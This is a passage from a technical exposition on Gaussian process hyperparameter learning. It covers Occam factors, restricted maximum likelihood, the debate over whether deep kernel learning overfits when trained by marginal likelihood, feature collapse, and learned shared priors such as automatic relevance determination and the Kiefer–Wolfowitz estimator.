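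This term also reduces the gain from shrinking the variances. With smaller signal and noise variances, the data determine the weights more precisely, so the Occam factor imposes a larger penalty. With independent features and fewer weights than observations, halving the residuals and both standard deviations now raises the log marginal likelihood by about $(N-p)\log2$ instead of $N\log2$. If there are at least as many independent features as observations, $HBH^{\top}$ is invertible by itself, so the marginal likelihood stays finite even when the signal and noise variances reach zero.

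The predictions improve as well. Far from the data, the variance of the function at $x_*$ is

$$\sigma_f^2+h(x_*)^{\top}V\,h(x_*),$$

where $h(x_*)$ is the vector of features there. For a straight line, the second term grows with the square of the distance, so the band widens steadily beyond the data.

We can compare the methods using two observations, 0.2 at $x=-1$ and 0.8 at $x=1$. The model is a straight line plus independent noise, with no other kernel and a standard normal prior on the intercept and the slope. If we fit the line by maximising the marginal likelihood, it passes through both points. If we average over lines, the matrix $HBH^{\top}$ is twice the identity. The table shows the log marginal likelihood under each method for several noise variances, and the standard deviation of the line's height at $x=5$ when we average. That standard deviation is zero in every row when we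 plug in the fitted line.

| Noise variance | Log marginal likelihood, fitted line | Log marginal likelihood, averaged over lines | Standard deviation of the line at $x=5$, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | −2.74 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 2.77 | −2.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 5.07 | −2.70 | 0.11 |
| 0 | unbounded | −2.70 | 0 |

At a noise variance of 0.1, the two scores differ by 3.2 nats. The Occam factor accounts for 3.0 of these, because the data reduce the variance of each weight to 1/21 of its prior value, and $\log21=3.04$. The fitted line's score rises by 2.3 nats each time the noise variance falls by a factor of ten, while the averaged score rises by only 0.04 between the top and the bottom of the table. The averaged score is still highest at zero noise, because a line can pass through both points, but even a mild prior on the noise variance would override this preference.

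The repair works only if the centre of the prior on $b$ stays fixed. Tuning both that centre and $B$ by maximising the marginal likelihood brings back the original problem.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

Statisticians have used a related correction since the 1970s. Restricted maximum likelihood estimates the variances only from combinations of the outputs that do not depend on the weights of the mean function. If the mean is an unknown constant, for instance, the differences between outputs do not depend on it. With $p$ independent features, there are $N-p$ independent combinations of this kind. The logarithm of their joint density is, up to a constant that does not involve the variances or the length-scale,

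$$-\tfrac12\,\hat r^{\top}K_y^{-1}\hat r-\tfrac12\log|K_y|-\tfrac12\log\big|H^{\top}K_y^{-1}H\big|,$$

where $\hat r$ holds the residuals from the best-fitting weights. The third term is what remains of the Occam factor when the prior on the weights becomes infinitely wide. Restricted maximum likelihood is therefore equivalent to averaging over the weights with a flat prior.

Correcting for the $p$ fitted weights in the mean function mainly replaces $N$ with $N-p$ in the estimate of the signal variance, $\hat r^{\top}A^{-1}\hat r/(N-p)$. With a constant mean and 50 observations, this changes the estimate by about 2%. With 45 features and the same 50 observations, maximising the ordinary marginal likelihood gives a tenth of the correct variance on average, even when the length-scale and noise ratio are known. The estimated standard deviation is then about a third of the correct value.

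Restricted maximum likelihood is attractive when nobody knows a sensible size for the weights, because it doesn't require choosing $B$. But it leaves no information about the variances once there are as many independent features as observations, as in the two-point example, whereas averaging over the weights with a proper prior still works. The restricted likelihood also can't directly compare different mean functions, because it is computed from different combinations of the outputs for each one. And it corrects only the variances, so the bands will still be too narrow far from the data if an analyst plugs in the best-fitting weights and ignores their uncertainty.

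Neither method works for all the weights of a neural network, because the output is linear only in those of the last layer. A modeller can average over the last-layer weights exactly, which Fortuin calls a Bayesian last layer. The columns of $H$ are then the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the weights that produce them are still hyperparameters. These weights now act through the covariance matrix instead of the mean function, so the log-determinant term depends on them.

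## Flexible kernels and the dispute over deep kernel learning

The log-determinant term in the marginal likelihood depends on every entry of the covariance matrix, so it is affected by a neural network inside the kernel but not by one in the mean function. Many researchers therefore expected the marginal likelihood to keep a flexible kernel from overfitting. Since 2021, two groups have disagreed about whether it does.

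### What a deep kernel is

A squared exponential kernel compares inputs by the distance between them, which works poorly for images, since two photographs of the same face can differ in nearly every pixel. A deep kernel first passes each input through a neural network $g$ with weights $w$, and then applies an ordinary base kernel to the network's outputs, which people call features:

$$k(x,x')=k_{\text{base}}\big(g(x,w),\,g(x',w)\big).$$

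Deep kernel learning treats the neural network's weights as hyperparameters and fits them, together with the length-scales, signal variance and noise variance, by maximising the marginal likelihood.

Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, traces deep kernel learning to Salakhutdinov and Hinton, who in 2007 trained a network by another method and then fine-tuned it with the marginal likelihood. Calandra and colleagues later trained the whole model on the marginal likelihood from the start, and mentioned that overfitting could be a problem with many weights. The name comes from Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, who made the method fast enough for millions of data points. They were more optimistic about overfitting, writing that the model's complexity is "automatically calibrated through the marginal likelihood" and that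 it therefore needs neither regularisation nor cross-validation.

The networks were large. For data sets with fewer than 6,000 points, their layers had 1,000, 500, 50 and 2 units. On a data set of gas measurements with 128 inputs, this gives about 655,000 weights for 2,300 training points, or more than 280 weights per point.

Their results were still good. On a data set of 53,500 CT scan slices, the root mean squared error was 0.34 with a deep kernel, 0.41 with a neural network alone and 0.59 with the best ordinary kernel. On Kin40K, a set of 40,000 points with eight inputs, the errors were 0.03, 0.11 and 0.06, in the same order. But squared error depends only on the predicted mean, so it would not reveal error bars that are far too narrow, which later turned out to be the problem.

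Joint training of the network and the kernel by marginal likelihood is still in use, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* teaches it.

### The argument that deep kernels correlate too much

In 2021, Ober and colleagues challenged the claim about automatic calibration. Their argument starts from the fact, used in the last section for the mean function, that the data-fit term is exactly $-N/2$ at the best signal variance. The matrix $A$ in $K_y=\sigma_f^2A$ now depends on the network weights as well as the length-scales and the noise ratio.

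This holds for any kernel with a learnable signal variance, which covers nearly all kernels in use. Two fully trained models can therefore differ in marginal likelihood only through the log-determinant term, and the penalty inside it has two parts:

$$\tfrac12\log|K_y|=\tfrac N2\log\sigma_f^2+\tfrac12\log|A|.$$

Ober and colleagues argued that an optimiser can do little to reduce the part of the penalty with $\sigma_f^2$, because that would make the fit worse. It therefore lowers the penalty mainly by reducing $|A|$, which shrinks as the points become more correlated. A kernel with a few hyperparameters can increase these correlations only by becoming smoother everywhere. A kernel with thousands can make all the training points highly correlated with little effect on the fit.

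They demonstrated this on a standard test problem with one input and 200 data points. The network had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features, for a total of 5,352 weights and biases. An ordinary squared exponential kernel gave a smooth curve, while the deep kernel gave a jagged one that extrapolated wildly outside the range of the data. The same network trained on squared error for the same number of steps overfitted somewhat, but less than the deep kernel.

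The training curves matched the argument. From five random starting points, the data-fit term settled near −100, which is $-N/2$ for 200 points, and the differences in the final marginal likelihood came almost entirely from the log-determinant. The learned correlation between a chosen input and every other input was close to 1, and fits with less correlation had a lower marginal likelihood. Both the correlation and the overfitting increased with fewer data points. Training was also unstable, with sudden spikes in the objective, and different starting points led to very different curves.

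### What the 2021 experiments found

Ober and colleagues then trained deep kernels on five regression data sets from the repository at the University of California, Irvine, averaging results over 20 random splits into training and test data. They used either full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step, or minibatch training, which uses a random subset of 32 or 100 points, so each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient. The table gives the log marginal likelihood per training point and the average log-likelihood of a test point. Higher is better for both.

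| Data set | Marginal likelihood, full batch | Marginal likelihood, minibatch | Test, full batch | Test, minibatch | Test, ordinary kernel | Test, network alone, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.47 | 0.47 | −67.55 | −1.12 | −0.33 | −132.41 |
| Energy | 3.01 | 1.21 | −2.63 | 1.22 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Kin40K | 1.41 | 2.62 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Power | 0.57 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
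| Protein | −0.32 | −0.35 | −1.86 | −1.29 | −1.00 | −1.09 |

On four of the five data sets, full-batch training reached a higher marginal likelihood than minibatch training but gave worse predictions. On Boston, the ordinary kernel had the lowest marginal likelihood of the three Gaussian processes, at −1.66 per point, but the best predictions. Overfitting mostly harmed the error bars. The full-batch deep kernel's root mean squared error on Boston was 0.41, not far above the ordinary kernel's 0.37.

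The 2021 paper claims that this partly Bayesian model can overfit more than a non-Bayesian network. The test scores support this claim on Energy, Power and Protein, but on Boston and Kin40K the full-batch deep kernel scored higher than the full-batch network.

Some of these comparisons are rough. The minibatch figures, and the full-batch figures for the three larger data sets, are variational lower bounds that summarise the data by a limited number of stand-in points, so part of the Boston gap between 2.47 and 0.47 may come from the looseness of the bound. The full-batch runs also stopped after at most 8,000 steps, while minibatch training on Kin40K took about 57,600, which could explain why Kin40K is the exception.

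Ober and colleagues concluded that deep kernels often work because minibatch noise regularises them, not because they achieve a higher marginal likelihood. People use minibatches to save memory and time, so a modeller who picks a batch size to suit the hardware also unintentionally sets the strength of the regularisation.

They tested this by raising the batch size on UTKFace, where the task is to predict a person's age from a photograph, with 20,000 training images, and on CIFAR-10, where the task is to sort small pictures into ten classes. They first trained a network in the usual way and then fine-tuned it as part of a deep kernel. They repeated each experiment with randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, which in effect enlarges the data set.

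| Task | Batch sizes | Bound, small batch | Bound, large batch | Test, small batch | Test, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 100 and 200 | 1.03 | 1.43 | −4.74 | −10.43 |
| UTKFace, altered copies | 100 and 200 | 0.14 | 0.45 | −0.76 | −1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 and 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.13 | −1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, altered copies | 100 and 500 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.64 | −0.84 |

In every row, the larger batch gave a bound that was at least as high but a lower test log-likelihood. The first row appears to show the largest effect but is the least certain, since it averages three runs with standard errors of 1.35 and 2.94. In that row, the error in predicted age fell from 0.38 to 0.34 while the model's uncertainty estimates got worse.

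The batch-size runs are weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood than they first appear. Ober and colleagues point out that the plain network's results on UTKFace hardly changed when the batch grew. But in the other three rows, the plain network's test log-likelihood fell by more than the deep kernel's, so large batches harm the error bars of ordinary networks too.

A better test keeps the pretrained network fixed and uses the bound only to learn the remaining hyperparameters. With large batches, fine-tuning the network raised the bound but lowered the test log-likelihood in all four comparisons. On 5,000 images of handwritten digits, the fixed network likewise had the worst training loss and the best test accuracy.

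### The reply of 2025

Wilson, Hu, Salakhutdinov and Xing, who had introduced deep kernel learning under that name, answered in September 2025 with *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. Their main objection is mathematical. The best signal variance is not a constant. It depends on the network weights and the length-scales through $A$, so substituting it back gives the last section's formula, with the outputs $y$ in place of the residuals. Apart from constants, that is

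$$-\frac N2\log\frac{y^{\top}A^{-1}y}{N}-\tfrac12\log|A|.$$

The original data-fit term has become a constant, but the first term here still measures how badly the outputs match the correlations in $A$. It increases if the optimiser shrinks $|A|$ in a way that worsens that match.

They also object that the 2021 reasoning would apply equally to an ordinary squared exponential kernel, which does not learn enormous length-scales in practice.

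The algebra is correct, but Ober and colleagues may not have overlooked the point. They set the signal variance aside because reducing it would harm the fit. The disagreement is about how strongly the remaining term constrains a flexible kernel.

The two sides disagree less about practice than the papers' titles suggest. The *Response* grants that the marginal likelihood can be misaligned with generalisation, and that one cause is overfitting when too little uncertainty is represented. It says that training a deep kernel needs care, and lists alternatives such as freezing a pretrained network, weight decay and training on the conditional marginal likelihood. It disputes that minibatches are essential, citing good results with full-batch training on small data sets, including in Bayesian optimisation. Those results show that full-batch training doesn't always overfit, but not how to predict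 when it will.

It also argues that the marginal likelihood favours short descriptions of the data, which may be part of why large networks generalise. That is true when the prior is already known, but a complete description would also have to include the prior, which here means all the weights.

Ober and colleagues do not seem to have published a rejoinder.

### A kernel that uses the targets as its feature

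Since both sides accept the same formula, the next step is to put a specific flexible kernel into it. Suppose the network gives each training input a single feature. Collect these numbers in a vector $v$, scaled to length 1, and use a linear base kernel, which multiplies the features of the two inputs together. Then

$$A=vv^{\top}+\lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. One eigenvalue of this matrix is $1+\lambda$ and the other $N-1$ are $\lambda$, so its log-determinant is $\log(1+\lambda)+(N-1)\log\lambda$.

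Let $s$ be the share of the squared outputs that the feature misses, meaning what is left after subtracting the best multiple of $v$, divided by $\|y\|^2$. The surviving data-fit term depends on

$$y^{\top}A^{-1}y=\|y\|^2\left(\frac{1-s}{1+\lambda}+\frac{s}{\lambda}\right).$$

If the network has learned to output the targets themselves, then $v$ points along $y$ and $s=0$. The quantity above never exceeds $\|y\|^2$, however small $\lambda$ becomes, so the surviving term offers no resistance. The determinant meanwhile goes to zero. Compared with a model of pure independent noise, the log marginal likelihood is higher by

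$$\frac{N-1}{2}\log\frac{1+\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which grows without limit as $\lambda$ falls. With 200 points, each tenfold reduction in $\lambda$ adds about 229 nats. This is the matrix $yy^{\top}+\varepsilon I$ from the discussion of overfitting towards smoothness, now with the signal variance optimised as well.

If the feature does not fit the training data exactly, the reply's objection applies, because $s/\lambda$ grows as $\lambda$ shrinks and eventually outweighs the gain from the determinant. When $s$ is small, the best $\lambda$ is close to $s/\big((1-s)(N-1)\big)$. At that value the model's noise variance is $s\|y\|^2/(N-1)$, which is almost exactly the feature's mean squared error on the training data.

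The table gives results for 200 points. The second column is the gain over pure noise when the network's output is the mean function, as in the last section, with independent noise around it. The third is the gain when the same output is the kernel's only feature. The last column is the standard deviation of the predicted function value as a percentage of the prediction.

| Share of squared outputs missed | Gain, network as mean function | Gain, network as kernel feature | Standard deviation of the function, relative to the prediction |
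|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230.3 | 226.0 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 460.5 | 455.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 690.8 | 684.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 921.0 | 913.3 | 0.07% |

Moving the network from the mean into the kernel lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4 to 8 nats. This reduction is the Occam factor for one parameter, the multiple of $v$ that fits the data, because that is the only parameter the model averages over. The log-determinant depends only on the covariance matrix, so it is the same whether producing that matrix took three adjustable numbers or the network's 5,352.

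The error bars barely improve either. Every function this kernel allows is a multiple of the network's output, so the model is uncertain only about the scale. Far from the data, where the network's prediction may be worthless, the function's standard deviation is still the same small percentage of that prediction.

Each side is therefore partly right. The surviving term does prevent indiscriminate correlation. If $v$ has equal entries, so that all points are equally correlated, and the outputs average to zero, then $s=1$ and the kernel gains nothing over pure noise. The marginal likelihood favors correlation that matches the targets. An ordinary kernel can't produce that for arbitrary data, but a flexible one can, which lets it improve the surviving term and the determinant at once.

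### The same result with a squared exponential kernel

Deep kernels usually have a squared exponential base kernel, so that kernel is a fair test of the reply's point about length-scales. Suppose there are $N$ distinct points with one feature each and no noise. As the length-scale $\ell$ becomes much longer than the spread of the features, the determinant of $A$ shrinks in proportion to $\ell^{-N(N-1)}$, and $y^{\top}A^{-1}y$ grows in proportion to $\ell^{2d}$, where $d$ is the degree of the lowest-degree polynomial in the feature that passes through all the outputs. Both results are standard.

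For typical outputs, $d=N-1$, and putting both results into the formula shows that the log marginal likelihood changes by $-\tfrac12N(N-1)\log\ell$. With ten points, each doubling of the length-scale lowers it by about 31 nats. This is the reply's case, and it explains why an ordinary kernel on fixed inputs does not drift towards infinite length-scales.

If the outputs lie on a straight line against the features, $d=1$ and the change in log marginal likelihood is $+\tfrac12N(N-3)\log\ell$. With ten points, each doubling of $\ell$ now gains about 24 nats, so there is no best length-scale. An ordinary kernel does the same when noise-free data happen to lie on a straight line, but this is harmless because a straight line is a sensible guess. A neural network, however, can stretch and fold the input axis until any data set lies on a straight line.

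This also explains the correlations near 1 in the 200-point problem. When the length-scale is long compared with the spread of the features, the kernel gives every pair of points a correlation close to 1. The signal variance grows to compensate, and the fit depends entirely on tiny departures from perfect correlation multiplied by that large variance.

### How close a trained network comes

Real networks do not reach the limit. The noise variance usually has a lower bound, if only for numerical stability, and the matrix becomes harder to invert as points become more correlated. The optimiser may also stop well short of the limit, as the spikes and scattered end points in the 200-point problem suggest.

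On the Boston dataset, a network with only two hidden layers of 50 units was enough to overfit. The outputs had a standard deviation of 1, so a model with independent noise and no features would have a log marginal likelihood of about −1.42 per point. The full-batch deep kernel reached 2.47, the same as a network that fitted each training point with normal errors of standard deviation 0.02. On test points, the root mean squared error was 0.41, about twenty times larger. The test log-likelihood was −67.55, which would correspond to error bars with a standard deviation of about 0.035 if they all had the same width.

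These runs included a small amount of weight decay, which did not prevent the problem. Ober explains that weight decay shrinks the network's features, but the optimiser then shortens the length-scales by the same factor, so the kernel is unchanged.

Zhu, Yuchi and Xie (2025) give the closest published match to the rank-one case in *Scalable Deep Basis Kernel Gaussian Processes*. They build a kernel directly from a small number of features, each computed by a neural network, which includes the linear case above. They show in theory that maximising the marginal likelihood of such a kernel can lead to rank-one solutions, in which the kernel uses only one feature.

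Zhu and colleagues also found this collapse in practice. Their example has one input and 20,000 training points, drawn from a smoothed step function with noise that varies across the input. When they trained the model on the exact marginal likelihood, the covariance matrix collapsed towards $yy^{\top}$, apart from a constant mean, and the model missed the variation in the noise. A shortage of data is very unlikely to be the cause. The Gaussian process assumed constant noise, which was wrong for these data, and they find that this mismatch makes the collapse especially likely.

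*Neural linear models*, also called networks with a Bayesian last layer, use this kind of kernel. *Learned Uncertainty-Aware (LUNA) Bases for Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* reports that these models, when trained in the usual ways, can drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce. Once the network has mapped the data onto one feature, the last layer's Occam factor has almost nothing left to penalize.

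### Feature collapse

A network can also correlate distant inputs by giving them the same features, which researchers call *feature collapse*. Maximising the marginal likelihood encourages this whenever two training outputs are alike, because merging their features shrinks the determinant without worsening the fit. The earlier example with outputs of 1 and 1 showed this effect as the correlation rose towards 1.

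Some collapse is useful, since a good classifier of animals should give all cats similar features. It does harm when inputs unlike any in the training data get the same features as familiar inputs, a problem that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes. A Gaussian process computes its uncertainty from distances between features, so it gives these unfamiliar inputs error bars as narrow as those of the training data. Ober treats collapse as one way that deep kernels over-correlate the data, and leaves open whether there are others. The rank-one kernel suggests that there are, since its features can all be different.

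The usual countermeasure is to limit how far the network can stretch or squash distances. A network is *bi-Lipschitz* if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for all pairs of inputs,

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|g(x)-g(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\|x-x'\|.$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops the network from separating near neighbours to fit noise. With a squared exponential base kernel, the correlation between any two inputs must lie between those of two ordinary kernels, one with length-scale $\ell/L_2$ and the other with length-scale $\ell/L_1$. The deep kernel is therefore nearly an ordinary one when $L_1$ and $L_2$ are close together, and it keeps most of its freedom when they are far apart.

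*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* builds the constraint into the network's design. Each block of layers adds a correction to its input, and spectral normalisation limits how fast that correction can change by rescaling each weight matrix according to the most it can stretch a vector. In the paper's demonstration, the constrained network did not map distinct points to the same place, and the Gaussian process's uncertainty was sensible again.

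The formal guarantee can be weak, however. If the correction in each block changes by at most 0.9 times the change in its input, one block multiplies distances by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9, and four blocks by a factor between 0.0001 and 13. Such a network may behave much better than its worst case, but the constraint does not ensure that it will. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the constraint needs a measure of distance between inputs, and a good one is hard to choose for high-dimensional data such as images.

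### Later evidence

*Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya, 2023) is the most direct check on the 2021 findings. It compares standard deep kernel learning with a new method that trains a deep kernel to match the uncertainty of another Gaussian process. On Boston, using a network with one more hidden layer than in the earlier experiments, the standard method had a test log-likelihood of about −550, which was far worse than before. On the three small data sets tested, it predicted the outputs well but its error bars were unreliable. When trained on 50 to 800 points from larger data sets, it overfitted strongly, and in some cases its predicted means were also much worse than those of the other methods.

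The gap nearly vanished with enough data. On all of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, standard deep kernel learning classified 95.45% of the test images correctly, against 95.67% for the guided method, with log-likelihoods of −0.19 and −0.17. On CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes, the log-likelihoods were −0.94 and −0.89. Deep kernel learning can therefore do well on large data sets and still overfit severely on small ones, which may explain why the two sides of the dispute report such different results. The large-scale runs also used minibatches, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of minibatch noise.

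Achituve and colleagues often found that a deep kernel with spectral normalisation did no better than a plain one. On CIFAR-10 the two had almost identical scores, and on CIFAR-100 the kernel with spectral normalisation was slightly less accurate, at 76.39% against 77.90%.

Researchers who build on deep kernels now mostly accept that unconstrained ones can overfit. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) says that a deep kernel can overfit its training data even when the determinant suggests low model complexity. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) lists feature collapse and overconfident predictions among the known faults of unconstrained networks, and uses Lipschitz constraints to address them.

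## When a prior learned from the data generalises

A variational autoencoder has millions of hyperparameters and often generalises, although a common rule of thumb is that type-II maximum likelihood is safe with a few hyperparameters and unsafe with many. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels*, write that it "can work well unless the number of hyperparameters is too large". The rule fits most of the failures so far, but a problem simple enough to solve by hand shows what it leaves out.

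### One prior for many effects

Suppose a laboratory measures $n$ separate effects once each. Measurement $y_i$ is normal with mean $t_i$, the true effect, and variance 1. Statisticians call this the *normal means problem*. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates each $t_i$ by $y_i$, with a mean squared error of 1.

Now put the same prior on every effect, normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and learn $m$ and $v$ by maximising the marginal likelihood. Averaging over $t_i$ makes each $y_i$ normal with mean $m$ and variance $1+v$. The best $m$ is therefore the average measurement $\bar y$, and the best $v$ is $S/n-1$, or zero if that is negative, where $S=\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2$. The posterior mean of each effect is

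$$\hat t_i=\bar y+\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac nS\Big)(y_i-\bar y).$$

Every measurement moves towards the average, and moves further when the measurements are no more spread out than noise alone would make them. This is James–Stein shrinkage with $n$ in place of $n-3$. With seven or more effects, the total expected squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true effects are.

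If each effect instead gets its own prior mean and variance, the marginal likelihood is highest at $m_i=y_i$ and $v_i=0$. The prior is then again a point mass on the best fit, and the estimates are the raw measurements.

An intermediate option is to fix every prior mean at zero and learn a separate variance for each effect. The marginal likelihood is highest when this variance is $\max(0,\,y_i^2-1)$, which makes the estimate $y_i-1/y_i$ if $|y_i|>1$ and zero otherwise.

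The table compares the three priors on 100 effects. The third column gives the average rise in log marginal likelihood from tuning when every true effect is zero, so the whole rise comes from fitting noise. The last three columns give the mean squared error per effect.

| Prior | Hyperparameters | Gain from noise alone (nats) | Error, all effects zero | Error, effects drawn from N(0, 1) | Error, 95 effects of 0 and 5 effects of 5 |
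|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean and one variance for all | 2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| One variance per effect, mean zero | 100 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| One mean and one variance per effect | 200 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the fifth column, an analyst who knew the true prior would have an error of 0.50, so learning two shared hyperparameters adds almost no error. In the last column, the prior with 100 hyperparameters beats the one with two, so the number of hyperparameters alone doesn't determine which prior does better. A single normal distribution does not describe 95 zeros and five large effects well, whereas separate variances can treat the two kinds differently. Separate variances do poorly on effects of moderate size, though, and for a true effect of 2 their error is 1.45, which is worse than leaving the measurement alone.

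The error of estimates made with a learned prior depends on how many effects inform each hyperparameter. Suppose the effects are grouped into blocks that each share one learned variance, the prior means are fixed at zero, and all the true effects are zero. The error per effect is then 0.33 with blocks of one, 0.07 with blocks of ten and 0.009 with a block of 100. *Convex vs nonconvex approaches for sparse estimation* (2013) proves a related result for regression, that a block's learned variance converges to the average squared coefficient in the block as data accumulate.

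Once the effects are averaged out, the measurements are independent draws from $p(y\mid h)$, and type-II maximum likelihood is ordinary maximum likelihood for that distribution. A prior shared by all the effects is therefore fitted to $n$ draws, while a prior private to one effect is fitted to only one.

### Automatic relevance determination

Learning one prior variance per coefficient is called *automatic relevance determination*, because a variance of zero removes the coefficient from the model. *Bayesian Masking* (2015) gives the same closed form for a regression with a single input. The learned variance is the squared least-squares estimate minus that estimate's noise variance, or zero if the difference is negative.

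Under automatic relevance determination, a coefficient whose true value is zero stays in the model whenever its estimate is more than one standard error from zero, which happens 32% of the time. Rudy and Sapsis (2020) prove this for linear regression with orthogonal features in *Sparse Methods for Automatic Relevance Determination*. They fitted 250 coefficients, of which 25 were nonzero, in 50 trials at several noise levels. The number of zero coefficients kept matched the formula, which predicts about 71 of the 225.

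The rate of false terms does not depend on the noise level. As the noise shrinks, the coefficients of these terms shrink too and the fitted function converges to the true one, but the terms remain. This does little harm to predictions, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which terms belong in an equation. Giving the method an inflated noise variance lowers the rate, to about 5% at four times the true value, but real effects then have to be larger to be kept.

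In Gaussian process regression, the same idea gives each input its own length-scale. If an input's length-scale becomes very long, the function hardly changes along that input. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) surveys the method and traces it to MacKay, whose entry beat about 150 entrants in a 1993 contest to predict energy use. In Cai's demonstration, 120 observations depended on only one of two inputs. The learned length-scales were about 1.7 for the relevant input and 140 for the irrelevant one.

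Cai then fixed three relevant inputs of decreasing strength and added more and more irrelevant ones, keeping 150 observations. At 40 inputs, the two strongest were still easy to distinguish from the irrelevant ones, but the weakest barely was. Cai calls this graceful degradation, and recommends the method for data sets of up to a few thousand points and roughly twenty inputs. Cawley and Talbot's results are less favourable. Separate length-scales raised the test error on nine of their thirteen benchmarks, several of which had twenty or fewer inputs. Qi, Minka and colleagues, in *Predictive Automatic Relevance Determination by Expectation Propagation*, also found that choosing relevances by marginal likelihood can overfit, and proposed choosing them by estimated predictive performance.

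No theorem guarantees that fitting length-scales by marginal likelihood finds the right inputs as data accumulate. Cai describes a theorem of this kind by Jiang and Tokdar, but it covers a prior that explicitly includes or excludes each input. One obstacle is that all the observations, however many, come from one draw from the prior. Zhang showed in 2004 that with an exponential kernel and ever denser observations inside a fixed region, the data determine the ratio of the signal variance to the length-scale but neither one separately.

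### Choosing the entire shared prior

If sharing protects against overfitting, it should still do so when the shared prior has no fixed form at all. The *Kiefer–Wolfowitz estimator*, also called the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator, is the extreme case. It picks, from all probability distributions $G$ on the line, the one that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int\varphi(y_i-t)\,dG(t),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This amounts to infinitely many hyperparameters, and a prior concentrated on the best fit might seem certain to win.

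A single prior $G$ can't put all its probability on every measurement's best fit, because it has a total probability of one to divide among all the measurements. If it puts an equal spike, or *atom*, on each of 1,000 measurements, each gets only a thousandth of the probability. For a measurement far from all the others, this makes the log marginal likelihood $\log 1000=6.9$ nats lower than if the measurement had a prior of its own. Measurements that lie close together can have a higher likelihood if they share atoms.

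Two measurements are enough to show when sharing helps. If they are at most 2 apart, the best $G$ is a single atom halfway between them. If they are 4 apart, the best $G$ has two atoms of equal weight, each within 0.002 of a measurement, so the estimator has nearly memorised both.

With many measurements, a prior with an atom on each one is not even a good choice. Suppose the true effects are normal with variance 1 and the measurement noise also has variance 1, so the measurements have variance 2. A prior with an atom on every measurement then has a variance of about 2, and adding the noise gives a predicted variance of about 3. With 1,000 measurements, its log marginal likelihood is on average about 35 nats below that of the true prior, because it counts the noise twice and so predicts too wide a spread.

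The exact solution meets a simple condition. For every possible location $\theta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\varphi(y_i-\theta)}{p_{\hat G}(y_i)}\le1,$$

where $p_{\hat G}(y_i)$ is the probability density that the learned prior gives to measurement $i$. The left side measures how much the measurements would gain, on average, from a little probability moved to $\theta$. At the optimum no location offers a gain, and atoms can sit only where the left side equals 1, its highest value. Counting atoms therefore means counting peaks in a sum of $n$ bell curves, one for each measurement. Neighbouring curves merge, so there are usually far fewer peaks than measurements.

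Polyanskiy and Wu (2020) proved in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models* that the number of atoms in the estimated prior is at most a constant times the square of the range of the data. Earlier theory allowed up to $n$ atoms for $n$ measurements, a number that very widely spaced measurements can reach, and Koenker and Gu had suggested from numerical evidence that the typical number was about $\sqrt n$. If the true prior has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the range grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. The number of atoms is then, with high probability, at most a constant times $\log n$, a bound that only doubles when $n$ goes from a thousand to a million.

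They also argue that the right number of atoms is on the order of $\log n$. For some true priors, a mixture with many fewer atoms could not be as accurate as the estimator is known to be. More atoms would bring no benefit, because some mixture with a constant times $\log n$ atoms generates samples that are practically indistinguishable from those of the true prior. They concede "some mild overfitting" when all the true effects are equal, because one atom would then be enough but their theorem still allows on the order of $\log n$.

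Han, Shen and Wu (2026), in *Self-regularization and structural adaptation of NPMLE for Gaussian mixture models*, largely removed that concern. They restrict the atoms to a known cube and allow $d$-dimensional measurements. If the true prior takes only finitely many values, the number of atoms stays bounded as $n$ grows. For any other prior in the cube, the number is at most of order $(\log n/\log\log n)^d$, which is an improvement even in one dimension.

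A free-form prior can also describe shapes that a normal prior cannot. In the example with 95 zeros and five effects of 5, an analyst who knew the true prior would have an error of about 0.05, against 0.56 for the learned normal prior and 0.37 for separate variances. The error of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz estimator approaches about 0.05 as measurements accumulate. However, the prior it learns is a handful of spikes even when the true one is smooth. Its predictions of new measurements are still accurate, but its error bars for a single effect can be badly wrong.

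People now use the estimator for denoising and for classification with many features, according to *Certified Algorithms for Gaussian Location Mixture NPMLEs via Discretized Gradient Flows* (2026). The maximisation is a convex problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. If it stops early, it can still return the wrong number of atoms, and *Nonparametric MLE for Gaussian Location Mixtures* (2025) gives a way to certify that number in one dimension.

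### Variational autoencoders

Variational autoencoders offer a possible defence of learning huge numbers of hyperparameters. All the decoder's weights are hyperparameters, because the model averages only over the hidden variables of each data point, which have a fixed normal prior.

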